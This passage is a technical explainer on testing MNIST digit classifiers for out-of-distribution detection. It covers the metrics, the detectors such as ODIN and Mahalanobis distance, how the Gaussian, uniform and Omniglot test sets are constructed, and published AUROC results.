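# Testing digit classifiers on noise and Omniglot: what out-of-distribution scores on far-away inputs show and do not show

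## The task: noticing that an input is not a digit

Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of recognising that an input comes from a different source than the model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they return one of their labels for any image. A program that reads handwritten digits on forms will eventually be given a letter, a smudge or an empty box, and without such detection it will output a digit for each. Much of the research uses photographs, but a good deal of it, especially the early work, uses MNIST, a small and familiar collection of handwritten digits.

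MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its makers assembled it in the early 1990s from digits that US Census Bureau employees and American high-school students had written on forms. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed it, by its centre of mass, in a frame of 28 by 28, so each image is a list of 784 brightness values. Each belongs to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. Classifying them is easy by current standards, and a plain two-layer network misclassifies only about 1.6% of the test images. The uniform preparation matters for detection because an image can differ from practically every MNIST digit just by being off-centre or having a grey background.

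A network for this task ends in ten numbers, the logits, one for each digit. The softmax function turns the logits f₀ to f₉ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / [exp(f₀) + exp(f₁) + … + exp(f₉)]

The denominator is the sum of the ten possible numerators, so the ten probabilities always add up to 100%. There is no eleventh share for "none of these", so even when the input is a letter K, the network spreads the full 100% over the digits. Lowering all ten logits by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the fraction. The top digit gets 94% whether the logits are one 5 and nine 0s or one −15 and nine −20s. Doubt can appear in the softmax output only as a flat spread, in which ten nearly equal logits give each digit about 10%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explained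 that flat spreads are uncommon because the exponential grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. For example, a digit whose logit is 3 higher than nine equal others gets 69%.

### Scores and thresholds

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, here MNIST. The 10,000 MNIST test images are in-distribution even though the network never trained on them. An input from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector gives each image x a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold λ. If higher scores mean "more normal", the detector accepts x when S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise.

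The threshold λ can be set without any OOD data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual choice, a value at which the detector accepts a high fraction of in-distribution inputs, such as 95%. At 95%, the detector rejects 500 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, however well it detects inputs that are not digits.

### Measuring a detector

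Suppose a detector gives five digits the scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and five OOD inputs the scores 0.93, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The two groups' scores overlap, and the standard metrics measure the overlap in different ways.

AUROC is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores as more normal than a random OOD input. Five digits and five OOD inputs make 25 pairs. Each of the top three digits beats all five OOD inputs, which gives 15 wins. The digit at 0.90 beats four and the digit at 0.60 beats two, for a total of 21 wins out of 25, so the AUROC is 84%. A tie would count as half a win. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of digits accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the share of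 pairs won.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five digits, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.60. Three of the five OOD inputs score above that, so FPR95 is 60%. One badly written digit causes most of this. A threshold of 0.90 would reject that digit and accept only one OOD input.

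To compute AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, we must first choose which group to call "positive". If we choose the digits, recall is the share of digits accepted, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are digits. When we go down the list from the highest score, precision at each successive digit is 1/1, 2/2, 3/3, 4/5 and 5/8. Averaging these values, a common way to compute the area, gives 88.5%. If the OOD inputs were ten times as common and the detector were unchanged, so that ten inputs shared each of the five OOD scores, precision at the last two digits would fall to 4/14 and 5/35, and the AUPR would fall too.

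| Metric | 5 digits, 5 OOD inputs | 5 digits, 50 OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 84% | 84% |
| FPR95 | 60% | 60% |
| AUPR, digits positive | 88.5% | 68.6% |
| AUPR, OOD inputs positive | 85.3% | 98.1% |

The same detector looks much worse or nearly perfect by AUPR, depending on which group counts as positive. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give formulas that show where the dependence comes from. With digits as positives, let t be the score of a random digit and FPR(t) the share of OOD inputs scoring above t. Then

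AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPR = 1 − P(OOD) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

where E is the average over digits and P(OOD) is the proportion of OOD inputs in the test. That proportion appears only in the second formula, once openly and once inside P(score > t), which counts all inputs together.

Researchers disagree about whether AUPR's dependence on the proportion of digits to OOD inputs is a virtue. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR alongside AUROC because they considered AUROC less than ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and they printed a random detector's score beside each value. When they pooled all their OOD sets for MNIST, that baseline was 20% with digits as positives and 80% with OOD inputs as positives. McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that AUPR is the better metric under imbalance; in their analysis, it mainly gives more weight to mistakes among the highest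 scores. In a test on noise or Omniglot, the proportion usually just reflects the sizes of the two datasets, which is a poor reason for the result to change.

FPR95 also depends on which class is treated as positive, and *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports that papers differ on this choice. If OOD inputs are the positives, FPR95 is the share of digits rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example above, that is 40% instead of 60%.

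Their study also shows that a detector with a fairly high AUROC can still miss many out-of-distribution inputs. They tested a detector called ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. ODIN's AUROC for distinguishing these images from photographs of house numbers was 90%, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 51% of the house numbers.

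### The detectors

The simplest detector scores an input by its maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier's unmodified softmax output gives to the top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline. It works to the extent that OOD inputs get lower top probabilities than digits do, even if those probabilities are still high.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, which modifies that score in two ways. It divides all logits by a constant, the temperature, which can be as large as 1,000, and it shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise the score of in-distribution images more than that of other images. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the shift using 1,000 images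 held out from each OOD set. A deployed system would not have such images, although they report that the choice of tuning set seemed unimportant.

Ensembles also use the output probabilities. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, from different random starting points and average their probabilities. When the networks all give the same digit a high probability, its average is also high. If five networks each gave 95% to a different digit, the highest average would be only about 19%.

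Other detectors use the features, the values in the network's last layer before the logits. For the Mahalanobis distance detector, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The score of an input with features z is

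M = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

or minus the squared distance to the closest class, where a deviation counts for more in directions in which training features vary little. This presumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues drops that assumption: it scales feature vectors to length one and measures the distance from the input to its k-th closest training example.

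The remaining two do not use the classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. If it is trained only on digits, it should reconstruct other images badly, so an input with a large reconstruction error can be rejected. However, *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) shows digits from classes absent in training that the autoencoder reconstructed better than at least 48% of the normal test images.

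Density models learn a probability distribution over whole images and reject images to which they assign a low likelihood. However, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They saw the same effect when they paired MNIST with FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes.

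Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object more generally that output scores measure uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, and feature scores measure distance from known features. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. For example, a scrawl halfway between 4 and 9 gets a low softmax score even when it is a valid MNIST digit. In one of their demonstrations, a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not have to learn the features that separate cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis detector told dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 54%, barely above guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. The demonstration supports the narrower claim that success depends on whether the training classes required the relevant features, so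 the choice of test inputs matters.

### Two kinds of shift

OOD inputs can differ from MNIST through a semantic shift or a covariate shift. A semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, such as a class the classifier was never taught. A letter K drawn with the same pen, size and centring as the MNIST digits is an almost pure example. A covariate shift is a change in how the image looks, such as its style, contrast or sensor, whether or not its class changes. A black 7 on a white background is an example, because MNIST digits are white on black. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and criticizes OOD benchmarks for not specifying which shift they are meant to capture.

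Researchers disagree on whether a detector should reject the black 7. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, count everything outside the source distribution as an outlier, even a familiar object from a new viewpoint. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, reserve the term OOD for semantic shift because they think a classifier should be able to handle a known class in a new style. This disagreement does not affect noise or foreign letters, since no digit label fits them.

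Near-OOD inputs look like the training data and differ mainly in class, while far-OOD inputs, such as noise, also look plainly different. This distinction follows *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that divides its test sets for MNIST into near and far. A detector can do well on a far-OOD set by responding to the unfamiliar class or merely to the unfamiliar appearance, and the AUROC does not distinguish between the two. Distance in this sense is a matter of degree, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) sorts its test sets into four categories: near, far, extreme and synthetic.

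### Why the tester has to choose

An AUROC compares two distributions, one of digits and one of OOD inputs. MNIST supplies the first, but the second is undefined, because "everything that is not a digit" describes a set of images without specifying how often each should appear. We would need those frequencies to draw a random OOD input.

One seemingly neutral solution is to make all images equally likely, but this tests the classifier on only one kind of input, noise, which a form reader is unlikely to encounter. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images of MNIST's size, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Drawing from them with equal probability is the same as setting every pixel independently at random, and the result is practically always noise. The set also contains letters and smudges, but they make up such a small fraction of it that nobody would ever draw one.

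Shafaei and colleagues face the same difficulty when they consider adding a "None" class to a classifier. It is unclear whether "None" should cover all other image vectors or only natural images, and a finite training sample can hardly capture its variety. In practice, according to Sun and colleagues, researchers define OOD by a distribution that simulates the unknowns a system will encounter in use. Noise and Omniglot, both used in Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 benchmark, are two such distributions.

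The test result depends heavily on the stand-in, as the ten scores above show. A tester whose OOD set contained only the inputs at 0.50 and 0.40 would report an AUROC of 100%, and one whose set contained only the input at 0.93 would report 60%. The stand-in can even change which of two real detectors does better. On one CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector did better than nearest neighbours when the OOD inputs were house numbers (an FPR95 of 9% against 28%) and worse when they were photographs of places (84% against 48%).

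Shafaei and colleagues recommend a test with three datasets. The tester sets the threshold using the in-distribution data and one out-of-distribution (OOD) set, then measures accuracy on a different OOD set. This guards against a threshold fitted to one kind of outlier, but the tester still has to choose the datasets.

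## How the noise and Omniglot test sets are made

The usual tests on noise and Omniglot go back to the benchmark that Hendrycks and Gimpel published in 2016. They counted the choice of standard tasks and metrics among their contributions, and they hoped that other researchers would take the tasks up. For MNIST, they trained a network with three layers of 256 neurons and tested it on five OOD sets:

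- Omniglot, handwritten characters from many alphabets (9,200 images)
- notMNIST, the letters A to J in computer typefaces (10,000 images)
- CIFAR-10bw, the CIFAR-10 test photographs turned to greyscale and reduced from 32 by 32 pixels to 28 by 28 (10,000 images)
- Gaussian noise (10,000 images)
- uniform noise (10,000 images)

Hendrycks and Gimpel write little in the paper about how they prepared the images, beyond noting that they are "resized when necessary". The steps are in their code, in a GitHub repository created in September 2016. It consists mainly of Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its output. The image counts above come from the code and output in *MNIST Softmax Stats*, a copy of the maximum softmax probability notebook on notebook.community, a website that republishes Jupyter notebooks.

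The benchmark also has a pooled result, labelled "All", which seems to leave out the uniform noise. The five sets hold 49,200 images, so if all were included, the 10,000 digits would make up 17% of the test. The paper gives 20%, which is correct if one set of 10,000 is missing. The AUROC of a pooled set is the average of its parts' AUROCs, weighted by size, and the reported AUROC matches this average only if the missing set is uniform noise.

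Later papers still combined images from other datasets with noise but changed some of the sets. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) tested an MNIST classifier on Omniglot, Gaussian noise, uniform noise and FashionMNIST. *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* (Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2021) used the same four kinds of input and added photographs of textures and a third type of noise.

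### Why these sets

Hendrycks and Gimpel give few reasons for their choice of test sets. They wanted both realistic images and noise, and they mention other datasets as one way to supply OOD examples. They describe Omniglot only as having images of handwritten characters instead of MNIST's handwritten digits. According to a comment in their code, they left out alphabets whose characters look like digits.

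The remaining reasons are inferences from what the sets offer. One line of code can generate any number of noise images in exactly the right size. These images practically never contain a digit, so nobody has to inspect or label them.

Omniglot is appealing because, like MNIST, its images each show a single character, without colour, and were drawn by many different people. It therefore seems to test whether a detector can pick out an unfamiliar shape, whereas a photograph of a frog differs from a digit in almost every respect. Omniglot was also new and free to download in 2016.

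### Uniform noise

A uniform noise image consists of 784 independent random numbers, one per pixel, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Dividing MNIST's original pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255 puts them in the same range. The result looks like static on an old television. Hendrycks and Gimpel generated 10,000 such images, and Abdelzad and colleagues used the same distribution.

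The noise images are random, but their overall statistics are nearly identical. The average of 784 independent pixels varies little, so almost every uniform noise image has a mean brightness between 0.47 and 0.53. MNIST's mean pixel value is about 0.13, because around four fifths of its pixels are completely black. A detector could therefore reject uniform noise by brightness alone.

### Several distributions called Gaussian noise

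A Gaussian (normal) distribution has two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation. N(0, 1) is the usual shorthand for a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Papers that report results on "Gaussian noise" do not all use the same parameters, and they differ in how they handle values outside the valid pixel range.

Hendrycks and Gimpel drew each pixel from N(0, 1) and did not clip or rescale the values. Only 34% of the values fall between 0 and 1, the range of a real pixel. Half are negative (darker than black), and 16% are above 1 (brighter than white). Such an image could not come from a scanner or be stored in an ordinary image file.

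According to a comment beside this line of code in notebook.community's copy, the test will fail if the standard deviation is 100, because that puts too much "energy" into the network. The comment also calls this case unrealistic, which is reasonable. But N(0, 1) noise is also impossible as an image, so realism does not explain why the standard deviation should be 1.

Abdelzad and colleagues drew pixel values from N(0.5, 1) and clipped them to the range from 0 to 1, replacing every negative value with 0 and every value above 1 with 1. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay (2020) did the same a year later in *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches*. Both limits are half a standard deviation from the mean, so 30.9% of the values fall below 0 and another 30.9% fall above 1. Clipping therefore makes about 62% of the pixels either completely black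 or completely white, and the histogram no longer looks like a bell curve.

A tester who works on the original scale of 0 to 255 might instead choose a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of 50, which is roughly N(0.5, 0.2) after division by 255. Both limits are then about two and a half standard deviations from the mean, so clipping affects only 1% of the pixels. These images are mostly mid-grey and have much lower contrast than the clipped N(0.5, 1) images.

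### How far the noise is from the digits

One way to compare these recipes is by the length of the input. An image's length is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A completely black image has length 0, and a completely white one has length √784 = 28. For pixels with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the typical length is

length ≈ √(784 × (μ² + σ²))

MNIST's pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a typical image, treated as a vector of 784 pixels, has a length of about 9.4. For uniform noise, the average squared pixel is 1/3, so the typical length is √(784/3) ≈ 16.2.

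In clipped N(0.5, 1) noise, the 31% of pixels at 1 contribute 0.309 to the mean squared pixel value, those at 0 contribute nothing, and the 38% in between contribute 0.127. Before rounding, these add up to about 0.435, so the typical Euclidean norm of an image is about √(784 × 0.435) = 18.5.

| Input, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Mean | Standard deviation | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.13 | 0.31 | 9.4 |
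| Gaussian, mean 127 and deviation 50, divided by 255 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 15.0 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.29 | 16.2 |
| Gaussian, N(0.5, 1), clipped | 0.50 | 0.43 | 18.5 |
| Black or white with equal probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 19.8 |
| Gaussian, N(0, 1), unclipped | 0.00 | 1.00 | 28.0 |

The unclipped noise of the 2016 benchmark is about three times as long as a typical digit. With a standard deviation of 100, its length would be 2,800, about 300 times that of a digit. Clipping also affects length. Limiting N(0, 1) noise to the range from 0 to 1 reduces its length from 28 to 14.2.

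The lengths also vary little within each noise set. Nearly all unclipped N(0, 1) images have lengths between 26 and 30, so 10,000 of them test a detector at roughly one distance from the origin. Drawing more images makes the measured score more precise without making the test more varied.

### Noise before or after normalisation

Many programs normalise their inputs before passing them to the network. They subtract MNIST's mean pixel value, 0.13, from every pixel and divide the result by the standard deviation, 0.31. The digits' pixels then have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 overall, and a typical digit's pixel vector has length 28.

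If a tester feeds N(0, 1) noise directly to the network, the noise has the same overall mean, standard deviation and typical length as the normalised digits. If the tester instead draws the noise on the original scale and normalises it along with the digits, its length is about 92, more than three times a digit's. In both cases, the tester could truthfully report using Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

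Tiulpin and Blaschko report that they first rescaled all images to the range from 0 to 1 and then applied the same normalisation as for the digits. They generated their 25,000 Gaussian images once and used them in every experiment, which removes one small source of variation between runs. However, their description of the benchmark does not give the noise's mean or standard deviation.

### Bernoulli noise, smoothed noise and distorted digits

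The third type of noise in Tiulpin and Blaschko's benchmark is Bernoulli noise, in which every pixel is either 0 or 1. The only parameter is the probability of a 1, which they do not state either. At 50%, about half the pixels are white and the image has a length of 19.8. At 13%, the image would be as dark as an average MNIST digit and have a length of about 10, close to a digit's 9.4. The 13% version would be a harder test for any detector that relies on brightness.

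All the noise so far has independent pixels, whereas in a digit, a white pixel usually has white neighbours. Smoothed noise brings some of this structure back. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe a recipe from earlier work by Hein and others that starts from the training images:

1. Shuffle the pixels of a training image.
2. Blur the result.
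3. Rescale the contrast.

The shuffle destroys the shape but keeps every brightness value, so a shuffled digit has the same mean, standard deviation and vector length as the original. The blur then merges neighbouring pixels into soft blobs and weakens the contrast. Averaging over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, for example, would reduce the standard deviation from 0.31 to about 0.10. The last step stretches the contrast again, but the brightness no longer exactly matches that of the original digit.

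Kristiadi and colleagues worked with house numbers and colour photographs, and used these images to train networks to be uncertain rather than to test them. The same steps work on MNIST. If a tester stopped after the shuffle, no detector could recognise the noise by its overall brightness.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a detector, separate from the maximum softmax probability, to tell clean digits from distorted ones. According to the code in a second notebook, also on notebook.community, they distorted digits by adding Gaussian noise, blurring them heavily or rotating them 90 degrees. They added noise to the zeros instead of rotating them, presumably because a 0 on its side still looks like a 0.

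The added noise had a standard deviation between 0.9 and 1.2. A digit with N(0, 1) noise added has a typical length of 29.5, compared with 28 for the pure noise in the test set, and the digit is hard to see. The Gaussian test images were therefore not really new to this detector, and its results on them are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

### Where Omniglot comes from

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum presented Omniglot in *Science* in 2015. They wanted to study how people and programs learn a new character from a single example, which requires many characters but few drawings of each. Omniglot has 1,623 characters from 50 real and invented alphabets. Twenty people drew each character online, for a total of 32,460 drawings. MNIST, by comparison, has ten classes with about 7,000 images each.

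Omniglot is split into a background set of 964 characters from 30 alphabets and an evaluation set of 659 characters from the other 20. In the original experiments, a program learned from the background set and was tested on new alphabets from the evaluation set. An OOD test does not need this split, but the split affects which images are in the test.

### From drawing to test image

An Omniglot drawing has 105 by 105 pixels and shows black strokes on white. Hendrycks and Gimpel's code turns it into an input for an MNIST classifier in three steps:

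1. Subtract every pixel from 1, which makes the strokes white and the background black, as in MNIST.
2. Shrink the image to 28 by 28 pixels.
3. Arrange the pixels in a list of 784 numbers.

Inverting the images greatly affects the test. If the strokes cover 5% of an image, its length after inversion is √(0.05 × 784) = 6.3, somewhat below a typical digit's. Without inversion, the white background would bring the length to 27.3, and the test would mostly measure whether the detector responds to a white page. Abdelzad and colleagues mention the shrinking but not the inversion in their two papers, so anyone repeating their tests has to guess whether they inverted the images or check the code.

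Even after inversion, the drawings still differ slightly from MNIST digits. Shrinking them by a factor of 3.75 leaves a three-pixel stroke less than one pixel wide, while MNIST strokes are usually two or three pixels wide. The code also does not repeat MNIST's scaling and centring, so an Omniglot character may be smaller than a digit or off to one side. The test therefore combines a semantic shift with a covariate shift, and a detector can succeed by responding to thin or off-centre strokes.

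Researchers also use different parts of Omniglot. Hendrycks and Gimpel took their images from the background set, while Tiulpin and Blaschko used the evaluation set. Tiulpin and Blaschko list 13,181 evaluation images, one more than the 13,180 that 659 characters with 20 drawings each would give. The two sets have no alphabet in common, so the two tests share no drawings.

### Characters that look like digits

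Some of Omniglot's characters are hard to tell from digits. The Korean script has a letter that is a circle, and Tifinagh, a script for Berber languages, has a circle and a vertical line. When drawn by hand and shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, the circles look like 0s and the line looks like a 1. Digit labels therefore fit these characters, although no digit label fits most Omniglot characters.

Hendrycks and Gimpel kept only 15 of the 30 background alphabets because the others "have characters which look like digits", according to a comment in one notebook. The comment in notebook.community's copy of the second notebook reads that they "have characters which overlap". In the printed output, digits made up 52.08% of the test. There were 10,000 digits, so the test had 19,200 images, and 9,200 of them came from Omniglot. At 20 drawings per character, that is 460 characters, or 28% of the whole collection.

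Abdelzad and colleagues do not mention such a filter in either of the two papers, and neither do Tiulpin and Blaschko. Whether the overlap is a problem depends on what the detector is for. If OOD means "from a source other than MNIST", a Korean circle is a valid test image. If the detector is meant to notice inputs that are not digits, the circle is mislabelled. A form reader that accepts it as a 0 has made no visible mistake, but the test counts this as an error.

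The overlap also limits the score that a detector can reach by judging shape alone. Suppose that 5% of the OOD images are indistinguishable from digits and that the detector separates all the others perfectly. It wins every comparison between a digit and one of the other images, and half of the comparisons with a digit-like one. Its AUROC is

0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 50% = 97.5%

If 5% of the Omniglot characters look like digits, even a detector that rejects every other character will accept some of these, because it scores them the same as real digits. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the digits, it also accepts 95% of the digit-like characters, so its FPR95 is 0.95 × 5%, or about 4.8%. The same calculation works for any share of digit-like characters.

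A detector can exceed this limit only by using something besides shape, such as the thinner strokes. An unfiltered test can therefore rank a detector that reacts to stroke width above one that recognises digits correctly. When two detectors score above 97%, a one-point difference may come entirely from how they treat the circles and vertical lines.

Removing whole alphabets is a crude remedy because it discards many characters that look nothing like a digit and can still miss some that do. A single overlooked circle adds 20 doubtful images. Omniglot has only 1,623 characters, so a tester could look at one drawing of each, remove the characters that resemble a digit and publish the list. Some cases would still be a matter of judgement, since a sloppy drawing of an unrelated character can also look like a 2 or a 7. Hendrycks and Gimpel also did not filter notMNIST, although a capital I in a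 plain typeface can look just like a 1.

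## What detectors score on noise and Omniglot

The scores below, for MNIST classifiers tested on noise and Omniglot, date from 2016 to 2021 and come from small networks. They show how these tests behaved, but not what detectors can do today.

### The 2016 results

Hendrycks and Gimpel scored each image by its maximum softmax probability, or confidence for short. Their network misclassified 1.69% of the test digits. Its scores on the five OOD sets were as follows.

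| OOD set | AUROC | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |
| Omniglot | 96% | 86% |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 95% | 87% |
| Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| notMNIST | 85% | 92% |

They rate an AUROC of 90% or above as excellent and 80% to 90% as good, though they call this rough scale debatable. By that scale, the detector did well on everything, even though the network's average confidence in its predicted digit was 91% on Gaussian noise.

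Detection can still work because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and digits score even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel's code prints a mean confidence of 99.6% on MNIST test digits for a closely related network. If a digit gets 99.9% and a noise image gets 98%, both scores are near certainty, but the detector ranks the two images correctly, and a threshold of 99% would separate them.

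The difference between 98% and 99.9% is also larger than it looks. If the other nine logits are equal, the top logit is 6.1 above them at 98% and 9.1 above them at 99.9%. The softmax function compresses this gap of 3 into about two percentage points.

A threshold that sounds strict may therefore be much too lenient. A programmer who took the probabilities literally and rejected every input with a top probability below 80% would accept a lot of noise.

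Confidence is also a poor guide to why an image is unusual. The network's mean confidence was 86% both on the digits it misclassified and on the Omniglot characters. A badly written 4 and a foreign letter can get the same score, so a detector that rejects Omniglot characters also rejects some badly written digits.

### Gaussian noise was harder than Omniglot

In the table, the detector did worse on Gaussian noise than on Omniglot, even though Omniglot characters are pen strokes, much like digits, and the Gaussian images were unclipped static with about three times a digit's vector length. The detector ranked 10% of the pairs incorrectly when comparing a digit with a Gaussian image, but only 4% when comparing a digit with an Omniglot character.

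Inputs that look nothing like digits were therefore not consistently easy or hard for this detector. Uniform noise looks just as little like a digit, yet the detector got only 1% of comparisons with it wrong. Across these five sets, the AUROC fell as the network's mean confidence rose, without exception. How much an input looks like a digit to a person matters only so far as it affects the logits.

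The result held in more than one training run. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a network with the same three layers plus a decoder that learned to reconstruct the input image. They report softmax scores for this network too, and their code contains the output of another run.

| OOD set | Main network | Network with decoder | Run printed in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99% | 99% | 99.0% |
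| Omniglot | 96% | 95% | 94.1% |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 95% | 98% | 97.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 90% | 88% | 86.8% |
| notMNIST | 85% | 87% | 86.1% |

AUROC was six or seven points lower for Gaussian noise than for Omniglot every time. Mean confidence varied more. On uniform noise, it was 83% for the main network but 71% in the printed run, although the AUROC was 99% for both. Once nearly all the noise scores below nearly all the digits, lowering the noise scores further barely raises the AUROC.

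The scores also depend slightly on whether the in-distribution group includes misclassified test digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper describes this group once as all test digits and once as only the correctly classified ones, and their code computes both versions. Leaving out the misclassified digits raises the score from 94.1% to 94.8% on Omniglot and from 86.8% to 87.5% on Gaussian noise, because the classifier tends to have low confidence on those digits.

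### A detector trained on distorted digits

The other detector in the 2016 paper, which learned to tell clean digits from distorted ones, scored 100% on all five sets after rounding. In the printed run, it scored 100.0% on both kinds of noise, 99.99% on notMNIST and 99.5% on Omniglot. It was trained partly on digits obscured by Gaussian noise, so its perfect scores on noise are not surprising.

The notMNIST score is more informative. If 1% of the notMNIST images had the shape of a digit, as a plain capital I does, a detector that judged only shape could score at most 99.5%. The score of 99.99% suggests that this detector also used something else, perhaps the size of the letters or their clean edges. It is therefore good at recognising that an image did not come from MNIST, which is different from recognising that the image does not show a digit.

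### Several detectors on one convolutional network

The 2016 network treated an image as a list of 784 unrelated numbers. In 2019, Abdelzad and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. It had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and classified 99.22% of test digits correctly. They ran several detectors on this same network, so differences in their results do not come from differences in how the network was trained.

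Each cell of this table gives the AUROC, followed by the FPR95 in brackets.

| Detector | Omniglot | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 97.6% (6.9%) | 98.9% (1.7%) | 98.1% (3.8%) |
| Entropy | 97.9% (6.7%) | 99.7% (0.8%) | 98.7% (3.4%) |
| ODIN | 98.8% (4.8%) | 99.96% (0.1%) | 99.7% (0.8%) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.4% (10.2%) | 77.7% (26.7%) | 78.2% (30.7%) |
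| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.8% (6.5%) | 98.7% (2.3%) | 97.5% (5.0%) |
| Mutual information | 97.6% (6.6%) | 96.7% (4.3%) | 95.2% (7.1%) |
| Early-layer detector | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

With the maximum softmax probability, Gaussian noise is the easiest of the three sets to detect and Omniglot the hardest, the reverse of the 2016 order. The two studies used different networks and different noise. Abdelzad and colleagues clipped their Gaussian noise to the valid pixel range, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel did not.

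Uniform noise is a rough control because both teams made it the same way. Its score fell by only about one point, from 99% to 98.1%, while the score for Gaussian noise rose by nine points. This suggests that the Gaussian score rose mainly because the recipe for the noise changed, although a change of network could have affected the two kinds of noise differently. The finding that Gaussian noise is harder than Omniglot comes from one kind of network and one recipe.

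### ODIN

ODIN improved on the plain softmax score for all three sets and came close to perfect on noise. Abdelzad and colleagues used a temperature of 1,000 and chose the size of the pixel shift using 20% of the OOD images. Without the shift, the noise scores were the same and the Omniglot score fell only from 98.8% to 98.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from the temperature.

At such a high temperature T, the top probability for ten classes is approximately

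p ≈ (1/10) × [1 + (top logit − mean logit)/T]

The detector therefore ranks images by how far the top logit lies above the average of all ten. This can reverse the ranking given by ordinary softmax confidence. A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 might have logits of 10 and 8 for these classes and −10 for the other eight. Its softmax confidence is 88%, because the top two logits are close. A noise image with one logit of 5 and nine of 0 gets 94%, so the softmax detector ranks the noise as more normal.

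The ambiguous digit's top logit, however, is 16.2 above its average logit, compared with 4.5 for the noise. At a temperature of 1,000, the top probability is 10.16% for the digit and 10.05% for the noise, so the digit scores higher. An ambiguous digit still produces strong evidence against most classes, and ODIN's score reflects that evidence. This plausibly explains ODIN's gain, although the published scores alone cannot confirm it.

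### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector did about as well as the others on Omniglot but far worse on noise, where its AUROC was about 78%. The detector got those scores with a pixel shift tuned on OOD images. Without the shift, it scored 91.7% on Omniglot, 66.3% on Gaussian noise and 72.1% on uniform noise.

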